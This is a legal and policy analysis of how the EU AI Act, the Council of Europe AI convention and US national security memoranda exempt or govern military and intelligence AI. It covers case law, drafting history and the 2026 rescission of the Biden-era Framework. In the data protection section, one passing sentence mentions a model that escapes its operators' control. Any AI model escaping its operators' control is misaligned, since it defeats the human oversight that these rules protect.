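If the software compares faces in live footage of public streets with a photograph of the suspect, the Act bans its use except for suspects of certain serious crimes. Even then, the police normally need prior permission from a judge or an independent authority. If the software analyses recorded footage, it is more likely to count as high-risk. The 2026 amendments postponed the duties for high-risk systems, so the police would face few obligations under the Act today.

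Once those duties apply, the police may struggle to meet them. Under the Act, someone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of its provider, including the technical documentation. The police force did not write the software and may not know how the company trained it. The 2026 amendments require the original provider to then hand over documents, disclose known weaknesses and give technical access. But this company's only sale was outside the Act, so it could argue that the duty doesn't apply to it. It may also have promised the army secrecy. Constantino and van der Linden ask what guarantees that anyone will meet the Act's requirements when a military system changes hands this way. Recital 24 does not provide such a guarantee.

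When the loan ends, the software returns to purely military use and falls outside the Act again. If the company then offers it to both armies and police forces, it becomes a dual-use system, and the company must make every copy comply fully with the Act, including those it sells to the army. The army still has no duties as a user.

Vogiatzoglou expects companies in this position to develop two versions, one that complies with the Act and one that doesn't, but recognises that the second may not be worth its cost because intelligence services often depend on the same commercial suppliers as everyone else. The exclusion should therefore matter most for products without a civilian market, such as targeting software.

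All of this assumes that suppliers and users describe their purposes honestly. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law gives the example of Pegasus, spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group. It was nominally for national security alone, but law enforcement agencies allegedly used it as well. The Center concludes that nobody can know in advance that a technology will only ever serve national security.

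Maggiore and colleagues go further and warn that police could freely use AI surveillance on climate protesters whenever they had national security concerns. In its guidelines, the Commission interprets the exemption much more narrowly. It treats police work, including preventing threats to public security, as law enforcement, and says the Act covers any AI system used for it. To be exempt, a police force would have to show that it was watching a protest exclusively for national security, which would be difficult for an ordinary march. But the guidelines do not bind the courts, and the Commission itself notes that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

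### The Court of Justice and national security

On 6 October 2020 the Court of Justice decided two sets of surveillance cases. In *Privacy International* (C-623/17), a campaign group challenged British rules requiring telecoms companies to pass data about their customers' communications in bulk to the intelligence agencies. *La Quadrature du Net* (C-511/18, with two joined cases) concerned French and Belgian laws that required companies to keep such data. Several governments argued that Article 4(2) put the whole subject outside EU law.

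The Court disagreed. It accepted that member states define their own essential security interests, but held that a measure to protect national security "cannot render EU law inapplicable". An EU directive already regulated how telecoms companies handle data, so it applies when a state orders a company to store data or hand it over. The directive also allowed states to restrict privacy for national security, which would have been pointless if such restrictions fell outside it. The directive leaves the matter to national law only when a state intercepts communications itself, without imposing duties on companies.

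The Court then accepted part of what the governments wanted by allowing a state to order companies to keep everyone's data for a limited time if it faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and present or foreseeable. Where private companies were involved, the Court thus treated national security as a reason that can justify a restriction, rather than as a reason to place a measure outside the law's scope.

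Vogiatzoglou argues that Article 2(3) contradicts these rulings. The Court reserved the exemption for purely governmental activity, whereas the AI Act extends it to any type of entity, including companies. Vogiatzoglou gives the Court's case law the same rank as the EU's treaties, which stand above regulations such as the AI Act, so the rulings would override the Act. Statewatch also sees a conflict with the case law on national security.

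A defender of the Act can reply that the exclusion is lawful because the Court decided a different question in the 2020 cases. There, governments wanted to escape an EU law that already covered the companies concerned. In the AI Act, the EU's own legislators decided which companies to cover. The judgments do not oblige them to cover every private supplier in every new law, and legislators who may regulate a whole field can usually choose to regulate only part of it.

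The Commission seems to share this view. Its guidelines quote *Privacy International*, but a few paragraphs later they give the example of a private operator that runs live facial recognition for a national intelligence agency, and treat this use as outside the Act.

The reply is convincing on whether Article 2(3) is valid, but it weakens the explanation in Recital 24. If the legislators could have covered private suppliers to intelligence services, they did not leave them out for lack of power. Constantino and van der Linden make the related argument that the treaty does not require the AI Act to exempt national security or defence. The EU's limited authority may well explain why the Act does not regulate an intelligence agency that builds and runs its own software, but it cannot fully explain why the Act also exempts a company that sells such software. The more likely explanation for the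 company's exemption is that governments wanted to protect their suppliers.

The rulings also limit what a government can call national security. In *La Quadrature du Net* the Court defined it as protecting the state's essential functions and society's fundamental interests from activities, such as terrorism, that could seriously destabilise the country. A threat to national security must differ in nature and seriousness from the general risk of crime and disorder. Vogiatzoglou notes that EU law defines public security in very similar terms, and that the difference depends partly on how immediate the threat is. A company cannot apply such a test when it puts a product on the market, because it doesn't yet know which threats its customers will face.

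Other EU law and national law still apply where the AI Act doesn't. If a telecoms company passes customer data to an intelligence service for AI analysis, data protection law governs the transfer, and the Court's 2020 rulings limit what the state can demand. Both the original AI Act and its amended version leave that law intact. The Dutch lawyer Anton Ekker told Maggiore and colleagues that the Act's exemptions would have little effect in practice, because many national and constitutional laws protect fundamental rights. Rosamunde van Brakel of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel was less reassured, because courts and oversight bodies mostly act after harm has happened.

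Data protection law is also a poor substitute where the danger does not involve personal data. It can restrict a database of faces, but it does little to restrain a model that helps design a weapon or escapes its operators' control.

The Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled on Article 2(3) yet. A case could reach it if, for example, a national regulator fined a supplier who claimed the exclusion, or if a traveller challenged a decision that a contractor's software had influenced. The national judge could then ask the Court what the exclusion means or whether it is valid. Statewatch expects substantial litigation over the Act, but secrecy makes cases about the exclusion less likely than most, since few people will learn that an intelligence service's software has flagged them.

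### General-purpose models built only for defence

The AI Act regulates models separately from systems. A model is the trained network, and a system is the product built around it, such as a chatbot or a targeting aid. Under Articles 51 to 55, developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, its developer must also test it for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

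The second and third parts of Article 2(3) exempt only "AI systems". Elsewhere in the same article, the legislators mentioned models whenever they wanted to include them. The exclusions for scientific research and for testing and development before release both cover "AI systems or AI models". Read literally, Article 2(3) therefore leaves a general-purpose model built only for defence subject to the Act's duties for models.

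The drafting history explains the difference but does not settle what it means. When Slovenia added the national security exclusion in November 2021, the Act had no separate duties for models. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) quotes the same draft, which treats general-purpose AI as a kind of system and leaves it largely outside the Act. A year later the Council still wrote about general-purpose "systems", and in October 2023 the negotiators were still discussing foundation models, as they then called them. The drafters may not have updated the security exclusion.

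The negotiators did update the research exclusions, however. Slovenia's draft exempted "AI systems" for research, and the final text added "AI models" to both research clauses. Someone therefore checked the exclusions for this point and left the security clause unchanged. That makes an oversight less likely, but still possible because the negotiators finished the text in a hurry.

Governments could fall back on the first part of Article 2(3), which applies to the whole Act and protects the states' powers over national security. A defence ministry could argue that it would lose control of its own weapons research if the EU inspected its supplier's model. But the first part mentions only national security, while the second also lists military and defence purposes, so a court might hesitate to apply the first part to all military work. The state could also invoke Article 346 of the Treaty on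 the Functioning of the European Union, which allows it to withhold information if it "considers" disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. This clause is at least partly self-judging. It would protect particular secrets but would not free the supplier from every duty.

The answer also depends on how the ministry gets its model. If a company trains a general-purpose model and sells it only to the ministry, the company has probably placed the model on the market. Under the literal reading, the company would then owe the model duties, even though any targeting system built on the model would be exempt.

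The Act's duties for general-purpose models apply to those who place them on the market, and a ministry that trains its own model and never supplies it to anyone hasn't clearly done so. However, Recital 97 treats some developers as having marketed a model once they put a system containing it into service. The Act also doesn't cover development before release. A military training run could therefore escape the model duties even without the national security exclusion.

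Most ministries are more likely to adapt a commercial model. The developer will already have had to meet the Act's duties for the version it put on the European market, so the ministry starts from a model that somebody has tested and documented. A civilian regulator will find it much harder to oversee the changes the ministry's engineers then make for military use.

The Commission's guidelines don't settle whether the exemption covers models, because they explain the Act's bans, which apply to systems. Until a court or the Commission settles this, Article 2(3) is an uncertain template for a frontier AI agreement, which would mainly regulate the training of models. Negotiators who copied the article word for word would exempt military products built from a model, but perhaps not the model itself. A government that wanted to keep its training runs secret would have to ask for a broader clause.

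## What the Council of Europe convention leaves out and why

Article 3 of the Council of Europe's convention, which sets out the convention's scope, covers national security and defence in separate paragraphs. Governments may leave their national security activities out of the convention, but the paragraph allowing this restates their duties under human rights law. The paragraph excluding defence does not mention those duties.

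### How the two exemptions work

The Council of Europe Committee of Ministers' *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024) has the wording that governments later signed. Under Article 3(2), a party "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to AI activities "related to the protection of its national security interests". The provision ends with the "understanding" that the party conducts these activities consistently with international law, including human rights law, and with respect for its democratic institutions and processes.

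A party is "not required" to apply the convention to national security activities, but it may choose to. A government could hold its intelligence service to the convention's principles and tell the other parties how it did this. The European Commission (2025) did not mention this option when it proposed that the EU ratify the convention, and described national security activities as excluded. Both readings have the same result for a government that intends to use the exemption.

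Article 3(4) excludes national defence without giving parties a choice: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." A party can still adopt similar rules for its own armed forces, but it would have no obligation to the other parties under the convention to follow them.

The drafters commented on both paragraphs in the Explanatory Report that the Council of Europe (2024) published with the convention. This commentary is not binding, but Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, treats it as a legitimate aid to interpreting the treaty because the negotiators agreed on it together with the text.

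Paragraph 32 of the convention's Explanatory Report says the national security exemption applies whatever type of body does the work, so it can cover a contractor as well as an intelligence service. Activities are exempt "only if and insofar" as they relate to national security, so the convention still covers a dual-use system when its intended use is for other purposes. If tax investigators and a counter-espionage unit share software that searches seized phones, the convention covers the tax investigators' use even if the state exempts the counter-espionage unit's.

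The drafters also kept ordinary policing in scope, including work against threats to public security, but only as long as national security is "not at stake". A detective who uses the phone software against burglars is clearly covered. If the same detective uses it to investigate a suspected bomb plot, the government could argue that national security is at stake and stop applying the convention. The AI Act would exempt the detective's work only if it served national security exclusively, whereas the convention requires only that an activity be "related to" national security, a test that a good deal of police work could meet.

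Paragraph 36 concerns defence. The drafters took the wording from Article 1(d) of the Council of Europe's 1949 founding Statute, which excludes "matters relating to national defence" from the organisation's scope. They added that international law still covers military AI.

Critics sometimes treat the two exemptions as one. Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights* reports that Nick Reiners, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, thinks the national security exemption weakens the treaty. Reiners gives the example of Israel's use of AI to select and attack targets in Gaza, which the convention would not affect. This use is military, so Article 3(4) would put it outside the convention even if Article 3(2) did not exist.

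Article 3(3) also exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention would therefore often not cover a laboratory that is still training a frontier model, whether it worked for a company or an army. Even without the security exemptions, this would make the convention a poor model for an agreement that limits training.

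### How the wording changed

The first draft, the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), came from the chair of the negotiating committee in June 2022. Its Article 4(2) excluded AI systems "used for purposes related to national defence". *Council of Europe Draft Convention on AI* reports that a January 2023 revision also expressly excluded defence.

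By the end of 2023, the draft convention had a separate clause on national security, but the negotiators could not agree on it. The draft that the Council of Europe (2023) published on 18 December contained four versions of the clause but only one proposal on defence, which suggests that the negotiators disagreed much less about defence.

| Version | What a state could do | Condition |
|---|---|---|
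| Option A | Not apply the convention to AI that protects "essential" national security interests, including through foreign intelligence | Only "if" the activity respects international law and democratic institutions |
| Option A2 | Much the same as Option A | Only "if" the activity respects international law |
| Option B | Take the measures it "determines are necessary" for national security | Consistency with its duties under international law |
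| Option C | Restrict provisions of the convention where this is necessary for "essential" national security interests | Only "if" the activity respects international law |
| Final Article 3(2) | Not apply the convention to activities "related to" protecting its national security interests | An "understanding" that the activity respects international law and democratic institutions |

Option C, a justified restriction, would have let a state restrict provisions of the convention without leaving it altogether, provided the state showed that an activity was necessary. Option B was close to a self-judging clause, because the state itself would have decided what was necessary.

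The final text is closest to Option A, but looser. The negotiators dropped the word "essential", so a state can now invoke lesser security interests. They also changed activities that "protect" those interests to activities "related to" protecting them, which could include training, research and administration. Finally, they replaced "if" with "with the understanding that". An intelligence service that broke human rights law would arguably have lost the exemption under Option A, and the convention's duties would have applied to it. Under the final text, the service would still have broken human rights law, but its government could argue that the exemption survived.

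The negotiators dropped Option B's self-judging verb, so other parties can dispute a government's claim that an activity relates to national security, but they have few means of doing so. The convention's supervisory body, the Conference of the Parties, consists of the governments themselves. It can make non-binding recommendations and help them settle disputes.

The defence exemption became broader too. The December proposal exempted AI systems "used for purposes pertaining to national defence", so the exemption depended on what a system was used for. Article 3(4) exempts all "matters relating to" national defence, which could include work only loosely connected to fighting, such as a defence ministry's use of AI to screen recruits.

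Few people outside the governments had a chance to comment on these changes. Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir, an Icelandic member of the Council's Parliamentary Assembly, attended the committee's plenary meetings but could not enter its drafting group, which admitted only potential parties to the convention. She reports in *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Ævarsdóttir, 2024) that the group settled the last compromises on scope too late for the plenary to analyze or debate them meaningfully.

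### Which governments wanted the exemption

No public document shows who proposed the national security clause. Stoyanova asked the committee's secretariat about the preparatory papers and learned in April 2025 that states' positions are not public. The Council has kept states' positions on its treaties confidential since the 1960s, when its ministers rejected a proposal to publish such papers. After some positions leaked in early 2023, the committee's chair, Thomas Schneider, called the leaks unacceptable and said delegates must be able to speak without being quoted in public.

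Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* cites a report by the news site Euractiv that the United States proposed the closed drafting group to keep countries' positions from becoming public. According to Euractiv's anonymous sources, the committee never formally decided on the proposal, but the secretariat recorded it in the minutes as if it had.

The clearest evidence of who wanted the exemption concerns the European Union. In a paper on the mandate for the negotiations, the Council of the European Union (2022) argued that the convention should follow the proposed AI Act on scope and therefore not address national security, "contrary to what is provided for in the zero draft". At the time, only the governments' own draft of the Act excluded national security. The paper was a basis for discussion, so it is weaker evidence than a vote, but it shows that the idea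 of excluding national security was circulating among EU governments at least a year before the four options appeared.

The EU also had a practical reason to want national security left out. Its member states have kept power over national security, so a convention that covered it would have fallen partly under their powers and partly under the EU's. The paper notes that, with national security excluded, the mandate did not need to mention this division. The Commission could then negotiate for all 27 states, and the EU could later join without them.

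There is much less evidence about the other governments. Statewatch published the Council of Europe's *Compilation of Comments on the Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a restricted document with comments from seven member states and one observer, Japan. Japan was sceptical of the defence exemption. It doubted that anyone could sharply separate a system's intended applications during design or development, because AI is generally a dual-use technology. It also asked how "national defence" differed from the broader term "national security". Sweden, which later defended the AI Act's exclusion, did not comment on the exemption. It did ask how to understand the preamble's reference to balancing human rights against "economic, security and other interests", and suggested that human rights might take priority.

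*The Council of Europe’s draft AI Treaty* (Global Governance Institute, 2024) reports that the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom wanted the convention to apply only to public bodies. This does not show that they were behind the national security exemption, because a government could want to spare its companies without wanting to exempt its intelligence service. Campaigners evidently held the United States responsible for weakening the text. In a letter to Antony Blinken, then Secretary of State, which Ævarsdóttir quotes, they told the United States to take an exception for itself instead of asking every other country "to sacrifice safeguards". But the quoted passage does not mention national security.

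Governments could have covered national security in the AI convention because, as Ævarsdóttir points out, the Council of Europe's powers in this field are not limited. The European Convention on Human Rights applies to national security work, and so does the Council's updated data protection convention, with some exceptions.

The Statute gives the defence exemption a firmer basis, but the drafters still had some freedom. The Council's members adopted the European Convention on Human Rights only a year after the Statute, and that convention can apply to their armies' conduct. Ævarsdóttir also notes that the Assembly has adopted a report on AI in defence. But in a 2023 resolution on autonomous weapons, the Assembly named the United Nations convention on certain conventional weapons as the right forum for regulating them. The Statute may therefore have discouraged the drafters from regulating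 military AI, but it may not have strictly prevented them from protecting human rights when armies use it.

The national security exemption is a more worrying precedent than the defence one, because governments had no institutional need to include it. The EU's division of powers may partly explain why they did, but the rest of the explanation is probably that they were reluctant to accept outside rules for intelligence work.

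### The case for a justified restriction

The critics agreed that national security can justify limits on rights, but they objected to an exemption that let governments impose those limits without justifying them.

The Conference of INGOs (CINGO) represents international non-governmental organisations at the Council of Europe. Its paper *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI* starts from the premise that existing treaties already accommodate national security. The European Convention on Human Rights and the two main United Nations covenants on human rights all allow justified restrictions for national security. The European Court of Human Rights gives national authorities some latitude in weighing security against rights, but CINGO cites *Handyside v. United Kingdom* (1976) to show that this latitude has never amounted to a blanket exception.

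CINGO therefore proposed two alternatives. The convention could leave national security unmentioned, in which case national courts would weigh it against human rights as they do under other treaties, or it could mention national security only as a ground for justified restrictions.

CINGO also anticipated the objection that the European Convention on Human Rights would apply anyway. That treaty binds only Council of Europe members, while countries all over the world can join the AI convention. CINGO argued that the European standards would apply to parties outside the Council only if the AI convention itself contained them.

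Others raised similar objections as the negotiations ended in March 2024. In ARTICLE 19's *Open Letter to Council of Europe AI Convention Negotiators*, civil society groups and experts asked the negotiators to reject blanket exemptions for national security. The Council's Commissioner for Human Rights said any exemption should have a basis in law and be necessary and proportionate. The network of European national human rights institutions warned on the last day of the talks that governments might use AI to increase surveillance, which could affect freedom of movement, assembly and expression.

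Ævarsdóttir reviewed these criticisms for the legal affairs committee of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly. She would compromise on private companies but wrote that she could not accept a full exemption for national security. On 18 April 2024 the Assembly, whose members come from national parliaments, adopted her proposal. The proposal, set out in the Assembly's *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024), would have deleted the defence paragraph and let a party restrict the convention's provisions where this was "necessary to protect its national security or national defence interests".

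This was largely Option C from the December draft, though Ævarsdóttir had left out the word "essential", which gave governments more latitude. A state would still have had to show that a restriction was necessary, and the same test would have applied to its army. The Council's ministers adopted the convention on 17 May 2024 with both exemptions intact.

### What the exemption takes away

The Explanatory Report answers these objections by stating that many human rights treaties cover national security, so a state that uses the exemption must still obey them. Any of its activities that interfere with human rights must have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right and, where the relevant treaty requires it, be necessary and proportionate. The Explanatory Report also states that the convention was not meant to create new human rights. On this view, a person whom an intelligence service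 watches using AI has the same rights as before.

This answer is fairly strong in Europe, where that person can eventually take the government to the European Court of Human Rights. It is weaker in the five non-European countries that have signed. The Explanatory Report also mentions the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which binds all five, but no court enforces it. CINGO was therefore right that the exemption would leave people in some countries less protected than in others.

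CINGO also replied, in Ævarsdóttir's summary, that if the convention only adapts existing rights to AI, there is no reason to exempt national security from it. This concedes too much, because the convention adds procedures even though it adds no rights. A party must have measures to identify and reduce the risks of AI systems throughout their life, document those risks and, where appropriate, test systems before first use. It must ensure that people can complain and, where appropriate, receive enough information to contest a decision. It must also assign a body to oversee compliance, and must consider whether certain uses call for a ban.

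If an immigration office uses AI to decide which visa applicants to reject, the convention's duties apply. The office should assess in advance whether the software treats some nationalities unfairly, and rejected applicants should have a way to complain. If an intelligence service uses the same software to look for spies among the applicants, its government can disregard these duties. Applicants can still invoke human rights law, but they may never learn that software was involved, and a court would probably examine the software only after it had done harm.

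The national security exemption matters less than the list of duties suggests, because the drafters left governments wide discretion. Ævarsdóttir criticises phrases such as "seek to ensure" and "where appropriate", which make the duties hard to enforce. A government that applied the convention to its intelligence service could meet many of the duties with its existing laws.

The exemption more clearly weakens reporting. Article 24 requires each party to report to the Conference of the Parties within two years of joining, and regularly after that, on how it applies the convention to public authorities and how it deals with private companies. Ævarsdóttir notes that parties have no such duty to report on their use of the national security exemption. A government doesn't have to disclose whether it uses the exemption, for which agencies or for how many systems, so the other parties cannot tell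 whether it has exempted one counter-espionage unit or half of its police.

A government that doesn't want to apply the convention's principles to private companies must say in a formal declaration what it will do instead, and must then report on it. The national security exemption has neither condition. Negotiators could have attached both without exposing any operation, since a government can name an exempt agency without describing its work.

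### Ratifications and declarations

All of this is still theoretical because the convention is not in force. Only the EU has ratified it, so it needs four more ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe member states. It will take effect three months after that, according to JURIST's *Council of Europe opens world’s first global AI treaty for signature* (2024).

The convention is not yet in force, although some websites claim it is. An August 2025 update to Werner (2024), *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, wrongly lists the United Kingdom, France and Norway among the countries that have ratified it and gives 1 November 2025 as the date of entry into force. The Council of Europe names the EU as the only party, and the Dutch Treaty Database, which keeps a dated log of changes, shows no ratification before the EU's. The United Kingdom and Norway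 have only signed, and France has not signed separately from the EU.

Fifteen of the Council's 46 members have signed the convention, most recently Albania in June 2026. The EU, the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay have also signed. None of the EU's 27 member states has signed for itself. The EU joined only for matters within its own powers, and it declared that it would apply the convention to private companies through the AI Act, which also excludes defence and national security. Even without Article 3(2), the convention would therefore not cover French or German intelligence services unless their governments also joined.

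Besides the EU, only Norway and Ukraine have made declarations, and the Dutch Treaty Database reproduces the full texts. Ukraine chose to take "other appropriate measures" for private companies and stated that the convention would not apply to territory under Russian occupation. None of the three declarations mentions national security, but Article 3(2) does not require a declaration to use the exemption, so these parties may still leave their intelligence services outside the convention.

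A reservation is a formal statement that a state does not accept part of a treaty. The convention allows only one kind, for countries with a federal system, so states could not have used a reservation to obtain the national security exemption. If the negotiators had left out Article 3(2) and allowed reservations on national security instead, each government that wanted an exemption would have had to request it publicly and in its own name.

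## What governs national security AI in the United States where civilian rules stop

The Biden administration wrote separate AI rules for the national security systems that American civilian rules exempt. The rules lasted from October 2024 until June 2026. They were public and quite detailed, so what happened to them is a good test of whether separate rules can fill the gap an exemption leaves.

### Where the civilian rules stop

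The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, issued memorandum M-24-10 on agencies' use of AI in March 2024. The Trump administration replaced it with M-25-21 in April 2025. Both memoranda require agencies to take precautions before using AI in decisions that could seriously affect people's rights or safety, but neither applies when the AI is part of a national security system.

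That term covers intelligence, command and weapons systems, as well as systems that handle classified information or are critical to a military or intelligence mission. As in the AI Act, the boundary depends on what a system is used for rather than who uses it, so routine business systems such as payroll do not qualify merely because the armed forces own them. The civilian rules normally apply when the army uses a commercial AI model to find errors in soldiers' pay, but not when it uses the same model to plan a troop movement.

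On 24 October 2024, President Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25), which gave the excluded systems their own rules. Biden (2024) warned that the country could lose ground to its competitors unless the government adopted AI with "responsible speed". He also committed security agencies to protecting human rights, privacy and safety as they adopted it.

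A companion document, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*, turned that commitment into binding rules for the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and any other department that used AI in a national security system. It provided that every federal use of AI fell under either the Framework or M-24-10 and its successors, but there were still gaps. For example, the Framework did not govern most basic and applied research, or the evaluation of a product that an agency was only considering buying.

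### What the Framework prohibited and required

The Framework prohibited nine uses of AI, most of them with a qualification.

| Prohibited use | Qualification |
|---|---|
| Profiling, targeting or tracking people for exercising their legal rights | Only if this was the sole basis |
| Suppressing free speech or the right to a lawyer | Only if unlawful |
| Disadvantaging people because of their ethnicity, sex, religion or similar traits | Only if unlawful |
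| Inferring a person's emotional state from data about them | Allowed for a lawful and justified reason, such as the health of consenting staff |
| Inferring religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation or political identity from biometric data | Only if biometric data were the sole basis |
| Estimating civilian casualties and other collateral damage before a strike | Allowed with rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff |
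| Making the final decision on a person's immigration status or entry to the country | None |
| Issuing intelligence reports based solely on AI output | Allowed with a sufficient warning to readers |
| Removing the human from actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons | None |

Of the nine prohibitions, only those on immigration and nuclear weapons had no qualification. Two others prohibited things that were already illegal. All nine applied only when an agency acted with the prohibited "intent or purpose", so an agency did not break them if its software discriminated by accident. The prohibitions were narrower than a list of nine banned uses would suggest, though the nuclear rule in particular was a real limit on the armed forces.

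Most of the Framework's practical effect would have come from its rules on "high-impact" uses. A use was high-impact if the AI system's output was a principal basis for a decision that could create or worsen significant risks to national security, human rights, safety and several other interests. The Framework presumed that certain uses met this test, including live biometric tracking for military or police action, classifying someone as a suspected terrorist, work on chemical or biological materials that someone could unintentionally turn into a weapon, and malicious software that rewrites its own code without human oversight in ways that risk unintended behaviour.

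Suppose an intelligence agency wanted software that searches travel and phone records and flags people as suspected terrorists. Before using it, the agency had to write down what the software was for, how it might fail, and why AI suited the task better than the alternatives. It had to test the software in realistic conditions and examine the data behind it. Where practicable, a reviewer who had not worked on the software had to evaluate it. The agency also had to check for large differences in accuracy between demographic groups, train its analysts, and take steps to stop them from trusting the software's output too readily. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks, the agency "should not use the AI".

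A person flagged by the software gained no right to be told or to appeal. But if AI had informed a decision to deny a federal employee access to classified information, the agency had to notify the employee, as far as the law allowed, and offer a human review where practicable. The drafters evidently thought secrecy ruled out such steps for intelligence targets. That is understandable, but it left the people with the most to lose entirely dependent on the agency's own checks.

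An agency's chief AI officer could waive any of the minimum practices for a particular system for up to a year, and could renew the waiver. The officer had to find in writing that the practice would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, would unacceptably impede critical operations, or would do exceptionally grave damage to national security. The officer could not delegate the decision and had to report it to the head of the department and the president's national security adviser within three days. The officer could not waive the prohibitions on particular uses of AI.

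Each agency also had to send the national security adviser an annual inventory of its high-impact uses, including those under a waiver. The Defense Department and the intelligence community had to publish the total number of waivers each year and how many were still active, without naming the systems. Oversight officials also had to write annual reports, unclassified as far as possible.

By its own terms, the Framework created no rights enforceable in court. Someone harmed by a prohibited use could still sue under the Constitution or a statute, but a breach of the Framework would not be enough to win the case. Only executive branch officials could enforce the rules, and a committee of senior officials at the National Security Council could change them.

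### What is known about compliance

Agencies had 180 days, until 22 April 2025, to start following the minimum practices. By then Donald Trump had been president for three months and had revoked the executive order that NSM-25 carried out. The Framework remained formally in force, but officials had good reason to doubt that it would last, and those who did had little incentive to build new review procedures around it.

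Little is publicly known about whether agencies followed the Framework's practices. They sent their inventories to the White House, where outsiders could not see them. Even a published count of waivers would have been hard to interpret, because each agency decided which of its own uses were high-impact. An agency with no waivers might have followed every practice or classified hardly anything as high-impact. The Framework asked an independent reviewer to examine individual systems, but nobody outside the executive branch was assigned to check the agencies' classifications.

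### What replaced it in June 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed NSM-11, which rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance". That guidance plainly included the Framework. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) described NSM-25 as outdated and said it had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and left the armed forces dependent on single suppliers.

The complaint about burdens has some basis. The Framework required considerable paperwork before a high-impact use could begin, and it directed chief AI officers to promote equity and inclusion, which the Trump administration opposes across government. But NSM-25 itself encouraged adoption, directing agencies to use powerful AI and to plan computing facilities that could run frontier models.

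The new White House policy has four pillars. Adoption requires agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. Adaptation requires them to start from commercial or open-source AI and build models internally only where security or the mission requires it. Assurance requires systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It also bars vendors from disabling or altering a system without the government's approval, which is widely seen as a response to the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic. Accountability makes commanders and agency heads answerable for how their people use AI, and bars agencies from using it to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unauthorised or unlawful surveillance.

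These are principles, and most of the detail was to come later. NSPM-11 gave officials 90 days, until 3 September, to produce three documents:

- an update of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons
- a policy for governing AI in national security systems, which OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems, a body that sets security rules for such systems, would write together
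- a classified annex on sensitive matters

Agencies had a further month to prepare standard testing methods and a strategy for managing AI risks.

The rescission took effect immediately, so for at least the first 90 days no general policy replaced the Framework. Security agencies still had to obey the Constitution, surveillance statutes, the law of armed conflict and their own internal directives. Some may have kept the procedures they had set up under the Framework, since NSPM-11 required them to revise their policies only after the new guidance came out. But M-25-21 still did not cover national security systems, and the rule that every federal use of AI must fall under one document or the other no longer applied.

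As of early December 2026, three months after the deadline, the Pentagon does not appear to have published an updated Directive 3000.09. It is unclear whether officials have issued the governance policy. NSPM-11 does not require them to publish it, so it could be in force without the public knowing. The same is true of the annex, whose contents are deliberately secret.

Work on the weapons themselves has continued. In September 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under a four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials want the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027. The memo, dated 30 November, says that if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation, the secretary "can delegate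 available authorities as necessary".

### The autonomous weapons directive

The Framework left AI in weapons to Directive 3000.09, so the rules for weapons stayed in place in June. The directive, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It does not ban such weapons. According to DefenseScoop (2026), it makes certain senior officials responsible for overseeing how the armed forces develop, buy, test, field and use them, with some exceptions.

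The directive's best-known requirement is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, complained to Congress that the phrase is undefined and that the Pentagon can rewrite the directive at any time without a vote. DefenseScoop says the department has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through the review, so outsiders cannot easily tell how the Pentagon applies the directive.

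The order to update the directive has therefore worried some people and reassured others. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a relatively obscure policy document that has become central to Washington's argument over AI and bombing. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, thinks the existing definitions need only an update, though the underlying problem is disagreement over what an autonomous weapon is.

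The directive's definition of an autonomous weapon matters because it excludes software that recommends targets and leaves the decision to a person, which is a growing share of military AI. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes Clark, an analyst at the Hudson Institute think tank, on how the American military used these tools in the 2026 war with Iran. Clark says planners now ask AI to match weapons to targets and work out how to carry out the attack.

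The Framework partly addressed this. It allowed AI to estimate civilian casualties only after rigorous testing and under trained supervision, and its wider rules for high-impact AI would have covered much other targeting software. The June rescission had its largest effect on AI that helps people decide whom to attack, because the weapons directive does not clearly cover it and the general rules no longer exist. The law of armed conflict still applies to each strike, but it has no specific rule on how thoroughly to test the software.

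### Did NSPM-11 remove the safeguards?

EPIC, an American privacy group, believes that NSPM-11 removed guardrails. Its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) contrasts the Framework's prohibited uses and minimum practices with NSPM-11, which in EPIC's view supports rights only in words and gives agencies little idea of how to protect them. EPIC also objects to NSPM-11's reference to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", since constitutional and privacy protections extend to noncitizens as well.

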